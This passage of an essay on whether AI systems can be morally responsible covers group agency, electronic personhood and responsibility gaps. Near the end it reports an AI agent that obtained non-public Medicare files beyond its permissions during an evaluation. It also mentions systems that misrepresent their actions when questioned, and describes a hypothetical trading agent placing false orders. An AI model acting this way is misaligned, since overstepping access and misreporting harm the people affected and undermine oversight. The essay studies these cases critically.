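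The theory challenges digital humanism less than it seems to, because Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. They call an agent accountable for a good or evil if it is the source, but responsible, and so deserving of praise or blame, only if it also has the relevant intentions. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so he was the source of an evil but not to blame for it. A rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, although the dog is playing a game. Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to blame software.

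In this theory, an accountable agent has no duty to explain anything to anyone. This kind of accountability is much closer to causal responsibility than to what the bank owes Anna. Digital humanists could therefore accept most of the theory and object only to the term "moral agent". The theory is right on the practical point that people can repair, isolate or delete a harmful program without first finding out who made it. But people can also repair a faulty lift or take it out of service without calling it a moral agent.

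### From companies to machines

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that a machine could in principle be a fitting target of blame. He starts with companies, courts and states. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its goals and information, as they do a person's, and List takes the success of such explanations as a provisional reason to think that firms really are agents. He defines an agent as something that represents how the world is, has goals, and can act on both. A bank is an agent in this sense, and so are some robots, but the pedestrians who happen to be on a street do not together form one.

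One might object that a bank's decisions are simply the decisions of its staff. An invented credit committee shows why this is not always true. Under the bank's rules, an applicant gets a loan if her income is sufficient and her credit record is clean. The three members of the committee disagree about Anna:

| | Is her income sufficient? | Is her record clean? | Should she get the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
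| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote on the two conditions, the bank approves a loan that two of the three would refuse. If they vote directly on the loan, the bank refuses it, although each condition has a majority who think the applicant meets it. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have generalised such cases, proving mathematically that a group cannot always follow the majority on every question and still hold consistent views.

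The members may still be to blame for what the bank does. List holds them responsible to the extent that they knowingly carried out the decision, authorised it or designed the procedure. But he thinks individual blame sometimes adds up to too little. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, yet no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the disaster. List would have blamed the company itself as well. The idea that groups can be responsible also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, which explains moral responsibility in terms of what "a person or a group of people" voluntarily does. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) uses the idea to support criminal as well as civil liability for companies.

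Wanting someone to blame is not enough to make something responsible. List points out that a hurricane is not responsible for the damage it does, even when no person is. He therefore sets conditions that any responsible agent must meet, whether it is a person, a company or a machine. The agent must have knowledge and control, and it must be able to judge whether its options are right or wrong and respond appropriately to that judgement.

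A bank can meet these conditions, because its compliance department and ethics committee can consider whether a decision is right, and customers can challenge it by giving reasons. Pettit calls such an organisation "conversable". List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not be conversable too. Engineers could program moral rules into it, which would make its conduct easier to check in advance. Or they could train it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which might capture human judgement better but would be harder to verify. In 2021 he did not claim that any existing system met the conditions. He requires consciousness for mattering morally in one's own right but not for responsibility, so a machine could deserve blame even if nobody could wrong it.

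List also denies that the people who build a system are automatically responsible for everything it does. He argues that parents shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a bank has control over an AI agent that parents do not have over an adult child. The bank chooses the agent's tasks, sells its services and can turn it off, so the bank's staff would often be responsible too under List's own criteria.

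The main difficulty with the company analogy is that companies consist of people. When Anna complains, the members of the ethics committee know what it is like to need money and to be refused unfairly. The people who handle a bank's paperwork understand it, unlike the woman handling the symbols in Searle's Chinese Room. Responsible companies therefore show that responsibility does not require a single brain, but they leave open whether something can be responsible when nobody inside it understands anything.

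List replies to this objection that conversability is what matters, whatever produces it. This is the functionalist view, so anyone who rejects functionalism about understanding will reject his reply. He also notes that a company's actions depend on what its members do at the time, whereas an AI system may run with little or no human input. This makes it harder to attribute the system's actions to someone else, but it also means that the system cannot rely on people's understanding as a company can.

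In practice the two cases may merge. The University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), a workshop agenda, begins with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group of both people and AI systems can be blameworthy. A lending department of two officers and an AI agent would be such a group. It is a more promising candidate for blame than the agent alone, because the officers would supply the understanding.

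### Standing as a social practice

The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh take a relational view, on which a machine's standing depends on how people deal with it and can change when their practices change. They think it is a mistake to begin with a list of properties, because nobody can look into another person's mind to check for the capacities that responsibility supposedly requires. People hold one another responsible because of how others appear to them and the relationships they already have. Gunkel is mainly interested in whether machines could have rights, but the same argument can be made about blame.

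The relational view describes well how people come to treat something as responsible, but it is less helpful when they disagree about whether they should. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow hanged for killing a child. The practice of the time made the sow a defendant, but hardly anyone today would say that it made her guilty. Likewise, if a bank taught its customers to blame "the system", that would be a reason to criticise the bank, not to blame the system. Coeckelbergh himself assumed in a 2020 article on responsibility for AI that only humans can be responsible agents, and he stressed what they owe to the people their systems affect.

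### Beliefs, goals and answers

When List wrote his article, few machines could discuss the reasons for a decision. By 2026 an agent built on a language model can read Anna's letter, say that refusing her would be unfair, and withdraw the refusal. This looks like what Pettit calls conversability, but it counts towards List's conditions only if the agent has something like beliefs and goals that guide what it does.

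*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four tests for whether an internal state of a language model works like a belief. The state should be mostly accurate, fit with the model's other such states, work the same way across subjects, and affect the model's output. If an agent represented the debt on Anna's record as belonging to another woman but still refused Anna because of it, that representation would fail the last test.

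In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They found that larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better than smaller models' choices did, which is some evidence of consistent preferences. But these choices are only answers to questions. An agent might consistently say that it prefers honest dealing and then deal dishonestly when it has a task to complete, so evidence about its goals has to include how it acts.

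Accountability is a further problem, because it requires that others can question the agent, discuss its answers and impose sanctions. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) illustrates this with Magna Carta, which in 1215 allowed twenty-five barons to demand redress from the king of England and to use force if he refused. Kun thinks that today's AI too often fails on all three counts. He also warns that some systems misrepresent what they are doing when people question them, so their answers may be false even when they are fluent.

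Language models have made the questioning and discussion easier, but not the sanctions. Kun himself wants rules that compel a system's developers and operators to look after its users' interests, and he thinks the purpose of sanctions is to improve future conduct. An agent that could explain why Anna was refused would help the bank account for the decision, but the bank would still have to make sure the explanation was true and fix the mistake.

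### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution on civil-law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission to consider several options, including making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (paragraph 59(f)). The same paragraph also mentioned compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who contributed to such a fund. According to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018), the new status could have given robots access to kinds of insurance normally reserved for people.

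Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois in France, opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission in March 2018, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). In an appeal to colleagues on the website of SIDO Lyon (2018), she said that she had modelled the letter on one by Elon Musk and wanted to fight "this drift". Euronews (2018) reported more than 150 signatories from robotics, law, medicine and ethics, and UP' Magazine reported 220. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that signed the letter, said that the signatories wanted European rules for robotics but no legal personality for robots.

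The letter's objections are not equally strong. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reports that the signatories accused the Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how far they can teach themselves. This was a reasonable criticism given what robots could do in 2018, but better machines could overcome it. The signatories also argued that giving robots legal personality could breach human rights law. That would be a serious problem if the Parliament had wanted to give robots the status of human beings, but supporters compared the proposed status to that of a company, which does not have the full range of human rights, such as the right to marry.

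The signatories answered that the company model does not fit either, because natural persons represent and direct a company. The same difference weakens List's analogy, and it also matters in law. A court can summon a company's directors, and a fine reduces the value of its owners' shares. An electronic person with nobody behind it would have no directors to summon. If there were somebody behind it, that would raise the question of why that person should not be liable directly.

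Many critics suspected that manufacturers would benefit most. List quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who said that by seeking personhood for robots, manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed this objection in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that legislators could make a machine a legal person, since legislators have done so with companies. But they argue that a machine's makers could use it as a liability shield by passing their obligations to it, which would leave injured people with a claim against a machine that could not pay. One of their precedents is the International Tin Council, which states set up to stabilise the price of tin. It collapsed in 1985 with enormous debts, and the English courts refused to make the member states pay them because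 the Council was a separate legal person.

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin, in *Philosophical Reflections on AI Responsibility*, object to electronic persons even if victims are compensated. They describe a fund that manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would pay into, and grant that a suitable insurance scheme might compensate people adequately. But they argue that responsibility requires reason, freedom and autonomy, and that even complex AI systems will not have enough of these in the foreseeable future, so an electronic person would be responsible in name only.

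This objection counts against the view that the new status would make a machine morally responsible. It is weaker against a purely legal arrangement, because liability doesn't require moral fault. List points out that a university can own buildings and sign contracts because this is useful to people, not because the university matters for its own sake. He would judge legal personality for AI systems the same way, by whether it served the interests of people and other beings that matter in their own right. He suspects that it would not while the systems' autonomy is limited. He adds that it should not excuse their makers and owners, just as a company's legal personality does not excuse its directors. Whether it would excuse them in practice depends on how legislators write the rules, which is what worries Bryson, Diamantis and Grant.

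List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take on that responsibility in full. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that demanding "moral" AI is too onerous when engineers may not be able to build it and regulators can check a system's quality in other ways. The reply also doubts that an agreement to transfer liability to a group can fill a gap without an independent reason to hold that group responsible.

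The Commission did not take up electronic personality, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself stated in a resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

### A trading agent with its own fund

A hypothetical case shows what electronic personhood would have changed. An investment firm trades shares using an AI agent that the law recognises as an electronic person. The agent's developer, the firm and the firm's clients have paid five million euros into a fund in the agent's name. The agent places large sell orders and cancels them before anyone can accept them. The share price falls, the agent buys at the lower price, and a pension fund that sold during the fall loses eight million euros.

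If the agent had legal personality, the pension fund could sue it without having to find out whether the developer, the firm or somebody else had made a mistake. The pension fund could collect five million euros from the agent's fund, but recovering the other three million would depend on a separate rule about the liability of the people behind the agent. If contributors to the agent's fund had limited liability, the pension fund might have to bear the rest of the loss.

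The law could secure the same payment without the new status. List himself suggests strict liability as a fallback, under which the owner or operator buys insurance and pays for any damage, even if no one was at fault. The firm would then owe the pension fund eight million euros, and the insurer would pay some or all of it.

Neither arrangement would show who was to blame. The developer might have seen the agent place false orders in tests and kept quiet, or a manager at the firm might have switched off an alarm because it interrupted trading. Or everybody may have taken reasonable care, in which case perhaps no person deserves blame, a possibility that the next section examines. The agent's fund would pay the same amount in all three cases, and if the pension fund then dropped the matter, nobody might ever learn which had happened. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka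 for an "ethical black box", which would help by recording a system's inputs and internal states as a flight recorder does. It would be useful whether or not the agent was a legal person.

### Punishing a machine

If an electronic person could owe money, legislators might also let the courts punish it. *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (Bhargava and Velasquez 2019) quotes the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who argues that it would be unreasonable to accept companies as criminals but not AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better. It also quotes Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who remark that companies take the punishment of other companies very seriously. In a passage about autonomous weapons that List cites, however, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody can hold a machine responsible because nobody can punish it.

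Sparrow's premise depends on what punishment is for. If it is meant to stop the trading agent from doing more harm, the firm can switch the agent off or retrain it. Floridi and Sanders suggest such measures, up to deletion without a backup. But the firm may be running forty copies of the same model, and deleting the one that placed the false orders would leave the others to do the same.

A court could also fine the agent to deter it, but this would work only if its engineers had made the size of its fund one of its goals. Suppose a set of false orders earns 40,000 euros, regulators catch one case in ten, and the fine is 500,000 euros. The expected fine is 50,000 euros, so an agent that maximises its fund will stop. If regulators catch only one case in twenty, the expected fine falls to 25,000 euros and the agent will start again. The agent is responding to the expected fine, not to the fact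 that cheating wrongs people. Some companies behave in the same way, but their managers can at least see what is wrong with it.

Punishment also expresses condemnation. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* argues that praise and punishment make sense only for conscious beings, which can feel pride and shame. List's account doesn't require these feelings, and companies themselves don't have them. But when a court condemns a company, it also addresses people who can feel ashamed of what they did, which might not be true if it condemned the trading agent.

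### Understanding or the right organisation

The dispute is therefore about whether a responsible agent must understand what it does, in a sense that goes beyond how it functions. List thinks the right functional organisation is enough. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld hold that a machine with the same organisation might only simulate understanding.

Experiments could show whether a machine has the organisation List requires. Researchers could replace the false debt in Anna's file with a real one and see whether the agent's decision changed for the right reason. They could alter the internal states that seem to represent the debt and check whether the decision and the explanation changed together. They could also test whether a trading agent keeps a promise when breaking it would be profitable and the agent has no sign that anyone is watching. A system that failed such tests would not be responsible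 on either view. If a system passed, List would have reason to call it responsible, but Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld could still deny that it understood anything.

Suppose Anna's bank replaces the members of its ethics committee, one at a time, with AI systems that give the same answers to the same complaints. Many people would agree that the original committee can be responsible for its decisions. The final committee is organised in the same way, but no person on it understands Anna's situation. Anyone who thinks it can no longer be responsible has to explain what has been lost, since its decisions and the reasons it gives have not changed, while anyone who thinks it still can be has to explain what Anna would achieve by blaming it. If the purpose of blame is to make the committee decide better next time, she may have lost nothing. If blame is a demand that someone recognise what they did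 to her, it matters whether the new committee can recognise anything, and better answers to complaints would not by themselves show that it can.

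## The case that sometimes nobody is responsible

Even if digital humanists are right that no machine can be responsible, it does not follow that a person is responsible for everything machines do. To show that someone at the bank is to blame for refusing Anna, one has to find a person there who met the conditions of control and knowledge, not just rule out the software.

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seemingly ought to be responsible for a harm, but no person or machine meets the conditions. The problem comes from three claims that sound plausible separately:

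- The machine is not responsible for the harm.
- No person or organisation had enough control or knowledge to be responsible for it.
- Someone is responsible for it.

Three claims cannot all be true of the same harm: that someone is responsible for it, that machines cannot be responsible, and that no person had enough control and knowledge to be responsible. List would say that some future machine might be responsible. Digital humanists usually look for a person who had enough control and knowledge after all. People who believe in responsibility gaps conclude that sometimes nobody is responsible.

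Many people would put the last claim more strongly and say that someone *must* be responsible. This can be a statement of fact or a demand. As a statement of fact, it is false wherever there is a gap. As a demand, it means that people should not create situations where nobody is responsible. A demand can be reasonable even when nobody has met it. The Vienna Manifesto makes such a demand when it requires decision makers to be responsible and accountable. The demand gives the bank a reason to organise its lending differently, but it cannot show that somebody was to blame for refusing Anna.

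### Learning machines and autonomous weapons

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) traces the debate to Andreas Matthias's article *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Matthias started from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for a machine's results if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This rule assumes that somebody can predict what the machine will do.

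Matthias argued that programmers lose the ability to predict and correct what machines do, step by step, as the machines learn. Programmers can read and correct a rule they wrote themselves, but what a neural network has learned is spread over many numerical weights, where nobody can read it. A system that keeps learning by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve, so its mistakes are not simply defects. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such machines do if nobody can predict it. Society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or admit that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer cover every case.

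He moves too quickly from single results to results in general. Suppose the bank's software refuses 20,000 applications a year, and a test shows that in one refusal out of 200 it has mistaken the applicant for someone else. The managers cannot know that Anna will be one of these applicants, but they know that about a hundred people will be refused this way. If they could prevent most of these mistakes by comparing dates of birth, and decide against it to save money, they are to blame for what happens to those hundred people, including Anna. His argument is stronger for kinds of failure that no test has revealed, because then the managers do not know the rate.

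Robert Sparrow made a similar case about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they become less responsible for its choices as it becomes more autonomous. The officer who sent it accepted a risk, as she would with artillery, but the aircraft, unlike a shell, chooses its own target. Nobody can punish the aircraft. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who understands too little to bear full responsibility but acts too independently for his commanders to be fully in control.

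Sparrow does not think people should accept this. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concludes that armies should not use such weapons because they cannot meet this requirement.

The argument applies only to a machine that is independent enough that people no longer make the decision, but not capable enough to bear the blame. An aircraft that merely mistook the soldiers for attackers would be more like a faulty missile, and investigators would ask who had tested and approved it. Even in Sparrow's example, an officer who had good reason to expect such an attack would be to blame for sending the aircraft.

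### Four gaps

Blame is only one part of responsibility that can be missing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which the table applies to Anna's case.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise at Anna's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame for the harm | Everyone took reasonable care, and the software still confused the two women |
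| Moral accountability | People who understand what they did with the system and can explain it to one another | The loan officer cannot say, even to himself, why he followed the score |
| Public accountability | An institution that can explain its decisions to citizens and face consequences | The bank belongs to the state, and neither its directors nor the minister can get an explanation from the software's supplier |
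| Active responsibility | People who know their duties towards others, and are able and willing to carry them out | Nobody has the task of checking whether the software confuses people with the same name |

These gaps can occur separately. If a programmer knew about the confusion and kept quiet, there is no culpability gap, but the bank may still be unable to explain its decisions. A gap in active responsibility exists before anyone is harmed, so it is the one the bank can most easily fix in time.

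*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) gives an example of how accountability can fail although people are at fault. A human resources employee in a public authority uses software that rates job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for every post, give her little time and have not trained her properly, so she does not realise that it is unsuitable for the post she is filling. When a rejected applicant asks for her reasons, she truthfully says that the rating seemed the fairest method available. Loi and Spielkamp argue that no reasonable person should be satisfied with this answer. Blaming the employee would not help, because her managers decided how much training and time she got. If applicants may question her but not her managers or the software's developer, the answer they get is only a formality.

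The managers in this example may well be culpable, but the applicant lacks an explanation from somebody who understands the decision. Loi and Spielkamp add that such problems come from delegation in general, not just from AI. An employee with a badly designed paper questionnaire could be in the same position.

Lima and colleagues argue that software that explains its own decisions could make this problem worse rather than solve it. They cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, and they suspect that a system that also gives reasons will attract more of the blame that would otherwise fall on its developers. An explanation can also shift blame to the person it is meant to help. If the software told Anna that she would have got the loan without the unpaid debt, it might look as if she could have changed the outcome, although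 the debt was never hers. The paper does not test this argument with an experiment, but the argument gives a reason to check who wrote an explanation and who benefits from it.

### Philosophers who deny the gap

Several philosophers think that ordinary moral practice can deal with all this. In *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017), Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer define a gap as a case where it is fitting to hold somebody responsible to a certain degree, but there is no candidate whom it is fitting to hold responsible to that degree. A gap can therefore exist even when some people are partly to blame. If thirty people were each slightly careless and the result was a disaster, the blame each of them deserves may seem too small for what happened. They argue that new technology does not create such cases as readily as people fear, because everyday morality already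 has ways to judge people who use things they do not fully control. For example, a farmer can be to blame for leaving the gate open even though he cannot predict what his bull will do.

Johannes Himmelreich replies to Sparrow in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He describes a responsibility gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what a machine did, although a person who did the same thing would have been responsible. He argues that there is usually no gap because military commanders have enough control to be responsible. The officer decides whether to send the aircraft, and that decision determines whether the surrendering soldiers live. In his view, she can have this control without choosing each target herself.

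This works well if the aircraft reliably does the same thing whenever she sends it, but less well if the aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers once in ten thousand flights. The officer then controls whether there is a risk, and if she knew about it, she is responsible for taking it. It is less clear that she is responsible for the deaths in the way that someone who chose to kill would be. Another officer may have taken the same risk without anyone dying, and many people would hesitate to call only one of them guilty of killing. People also disagree about such cases when the risk comes from a car or a gun, so the disagreement is not specific to automated machines.

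In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility is a flexible practice with several forms. Even when it would be wrong to blame someone, it may be right to ask her for an explanation or to expect her to make amends. This is a good reason not to despair when nobody is guilty, but it does not fill a culpability gap. A bank that explains its mistake and compensates Anna has done what it owes her, but if everyone there had taken proper care, there would still be nobody to blame.

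Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He accepts that responsibility gaps may exist, but asks when they occur and why they would matter. Nobody thinks that every harm without a culprit is a gap. If a bridge collapses even though its engineers were careful, people call it an accident. Those who believe in gaps have to explain why a learning system that fails despite everyone's care is different.

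Himmelreich's comparison with a person only partly explains how a gap differs from an accident, because an avalanche can also do things for which people would blame a person. A better explanation is that automation can remove somebody who would otherwise have had to answer for the outcome. Before the bank bought its software, a loan officer compared names and addresses, and he would have had to explain himself to Anna if he had mixed up two customers. Building a bridge does not remove such a person. If this is the difference, the bank partly created the gap, and its managers can be asked why they removed the officer without putting anyone in his place.

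Königs also doubts that responsibility gaps would be as harmful as people fear. A legal duty to pay for damage gives developers a reason to be careful whether or not anyone is morally at fault. The worry that they will be careless if nobody can blame them therefore supports better liability rules more than it supports giving up the technology.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody would otherwise be responsible, perhaps someone can volunteer to be. Lima and colleagues describe a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens for automated warfare, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous devices do. They note that some makers of self-driving cars have similarly promised to take responsibility for any accidents their cars cause.

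Such a promise can create real duties. Suppose a director of Anna's bank declares, before the software is used, that she will answer for every mistake it makes. Anna then knows whom to write to, and the director owes her an explanation and a remedy. The director also has a reason to find out how the software works and to delay its launch if tests go badly. The promise would therefore help close the gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

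Making a director answer for software does not make her guilty when it fails. If she took every reasonable precaution and the software still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, she may have to pay and resign, but she would have done nothing wrong. She would be like a government minister who answers for decisions she could not review. People might accept this arrangement because it keeps someone attentive and gives victims a person to turn to.

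The arrangement is also open to abuse. A bank could pay somebody to take the blame but give him no power to stop the software. His resignation might satisfy the public while the people who made the decisions kept their jobs. The promise is meaningful only if the person making it knows the risks, is free to refuse, and has the authority to block the system's use. It also helps if that person has a reputation to lose.

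### Danaher's defence of some gaps

John Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), he warned that people want to punish somebody when a machine causes harm, and that they may punish a scapegoat if nobody is to blame. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which every option seriously wrongs someone, such as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years, even if nobody could have chosen better. Danaher argues that handing such choices to a machine can be good because it spares people this burden. He does not recommend it for every hard decision, and he accepts that delegation has drawbacks.

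The relief may be smaller than it appears, because somebody has to tell the ventilator program whether to favour the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first. The people who choose the criterion make the tragic choice for all future patients. Not having to look at those patients may make the decision easier to bear, but also easier to take lightly. A lottery would relieve the hospital's staff similarly and be easier to explain to the families.

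Danaher's argument would not excuse Anna's bank. The bank did not have to wrong one customer to help another, and a correct record would have harmed nobody. His defence covers a limited class of choices, and an organisation that appeals to it has to show that its decisions belong to that class.

### Responsibility for the system

Within digital humanism, *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) proposes to prevent gaps in responsibility by spreading it over several layers. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Under this proposal, engineers are responsible for the design, including its safeguards, and operators for monitoring the system and intervening where necessary. Companies and regulators are responsible for supervision, and anyone who builds or uses a system that shapes people's habits is responsible for preventing manipulation. The machines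 have only "functional responsibility", meaning that they have a task and a log records how they carry it out. Dodig-Crnkovic denies that they are moral agents.

Dodig-Crnkovic developed the model for systems that control other systems. In one of her examples, a program at a road junction grants or refuses requests from driverless cars to cross. No human could judge each request in time. The Vienna Manifesto requires humans to keep making decisions that could affect human rights, but she accepts that human intervention in real time may be technologically impossible. She locates responsibility in how people design and supervise the system rather than in how close they are to a particular decision. This version of digital humanism is more realistic, although it gives up part of the Manifesto's requirement.

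Dodig-Crnkovic's most practical suggestion is a responsibility map, a record made during design and deployment of who holds which responsibility. It would probably have helped Anna. If the map had listed the task of matching names to debts, the bank would have had to appoint someone to check it, and an empty line would have revealed the problem before it harmed any customer. But a map cannot guarantee that somebody will be to blame, because everyone on it might do their jobs carefully and the system might still fail in a way that nobody expected. Dodig-Crnkovic writes that ultimate moral responsibility must stay with people and institutions. Her model shows how to organise that responsibility, but not that they will always meet the conditions for blame.

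The philosopher Eva Buddeberg makes a broader proposal in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She distinguishes three meanings of responsibility: being liable for what one has done, having a task to look after, and owing others a justification. She thinks the debate about AI concentrates too much on liability and neglects a responsibility that people share before anyone has assigned particular tasks, which is to examine whether AI systems and the rules for them are just.

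Buddeberg takes the idea of shared responsibility from two philosophers. Karl-Otto Apel held that people who can discuss their problems with one another are jointly responsible for discovering those problems and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. Iris Marion Young, who wrote about sweatshops, argued that everyone in an unjust system shares a duty to change it, in proportion to their position and power. She thought the ordinary model of liability lets people avoid responsibility too easily by saying they did not know, only did what their employer wanted, or were powerless against the market. Buddeberg applies these ideas to the case of the poorly paid workers, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, who prepare the data for AI systems.

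One can object that nobody acts on a responsibility that everybody shares. If Anna complains and the bank replies that society as a whole should reflect on credit scoring, she is no better off. Buddeberg does not intend shared responsibility to replace individual responsibility, and Apel's version even requires people to make sure that someone gets the task. A more serious difficulty is that Young includes victims among those who share responsibility, because they know the injustice best and have the strongest motive to fight it. She does not mean that they are to blame for it, but a company could easily blur the difference between responsibility and blame, which is the kind of scapegoating that Lima and colleagues warn about.

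Buddeberg's contribution is most useful when a system is too complicated for anyone to explain a single result. She points out that a human intermediary cannot justify the result either, and can only explain why people used the system or what they intended. The bank may be unable to say why the software gave Anna her exact score, but people can still ask why the bank relies on such software, how often the software makes mistakes, and whether the bank heard customers before introducing it. These questions have answers even if nobody is to blame for the particular mistake.

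### The Medicare incident

A recent case from Australia shows how the four gaps look in practice. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was researching medical spending. It obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, without permission. OpenAI later said that its review had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who knew about it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

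| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent obtains the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs of its agents |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email in a daily check |
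| 14 September | The head of information security alerts other technology executives at the agency |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the problem exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute are informed |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The news took nine more days to reach the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who made it public in late September.

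On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he apologised first and said the company should have handled its responsibilities better. He called the access accidental and, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, said it should not have happened. He gave two reasons for the delay. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. KBC reports that he also said OpenAI's staff saw the incident as a technical matter, so they wrote to technical staff instead of ministers. Kwon accepted that neither the delay nor the choice of recipient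 was good enough. He also agreed that the agency might never have noticed the access if OpenAI had not written to it.

The public accountability gap came closest to closing when elected representatives questioned a senior officer of the company in public, and he explained the delay and conceded that it was wrong. It did not close completely, because accountability also includes the possibility of consequences. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, states that the agent had broken no current law, that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The government also left questions open about its own response. Its agency took a day and a half to read the email, and the documents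 about its response came out only after a senator asked for them.

The hearing narrowed the gap in active responsibility. Kwon said OpenAI would in future notify those affected at once, even before it had all the facts. He said it now monitored models in real time during training tests, and that this had enabled it to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is some evidence that the new procedure works, though it comes from the company itself. The commitment was voluntary, so the company could weaken it later.

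Moral accountability requires the people who built and ran the agent to understand what it did and to explain it to one another and to those affected. Kwon could explain the decisions of OpenAI's staff after August. The company said the agent had been searching for answers during an evaluation. This describes what the agent was doing, but not why it went beyond what it was allowed to do or whether anybody at OpenAI had considered that it might.

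The delay in telling the Australian government left little culpability gap. People at OpenAI knew about the incident by 12 August and could have written to the government that day. Kwon's apology named no individual, but the company's records should show who decided to wait. It is less clear whether anyone was to blame for the access itself. OpenAI accepted that it should not have happened, but that would be true whether a manager made a careless decision or the failure was one that nobody could reasonably have expected.

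### A real gap or an unassigned duty

OpenAI could say that nobody had told it whom to inform or how soon. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that, after a similar incident involving a German wiki, the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. But legislators can write one. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act gives providers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents, and two days for the gravest, whereas no American law required OpenAI to disclose them. If legislators can create the missing duty by setting a legal deadline, its absence was a failure to assign responsibility and doesn't show that nobody could have been responsible.

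Australia has begun to assign responsibility. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator with significant penalties, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says immediate reporting will become mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), however, notes that the review only asks officials to consider reporting rules, and sets neither a duty nor a starting date.

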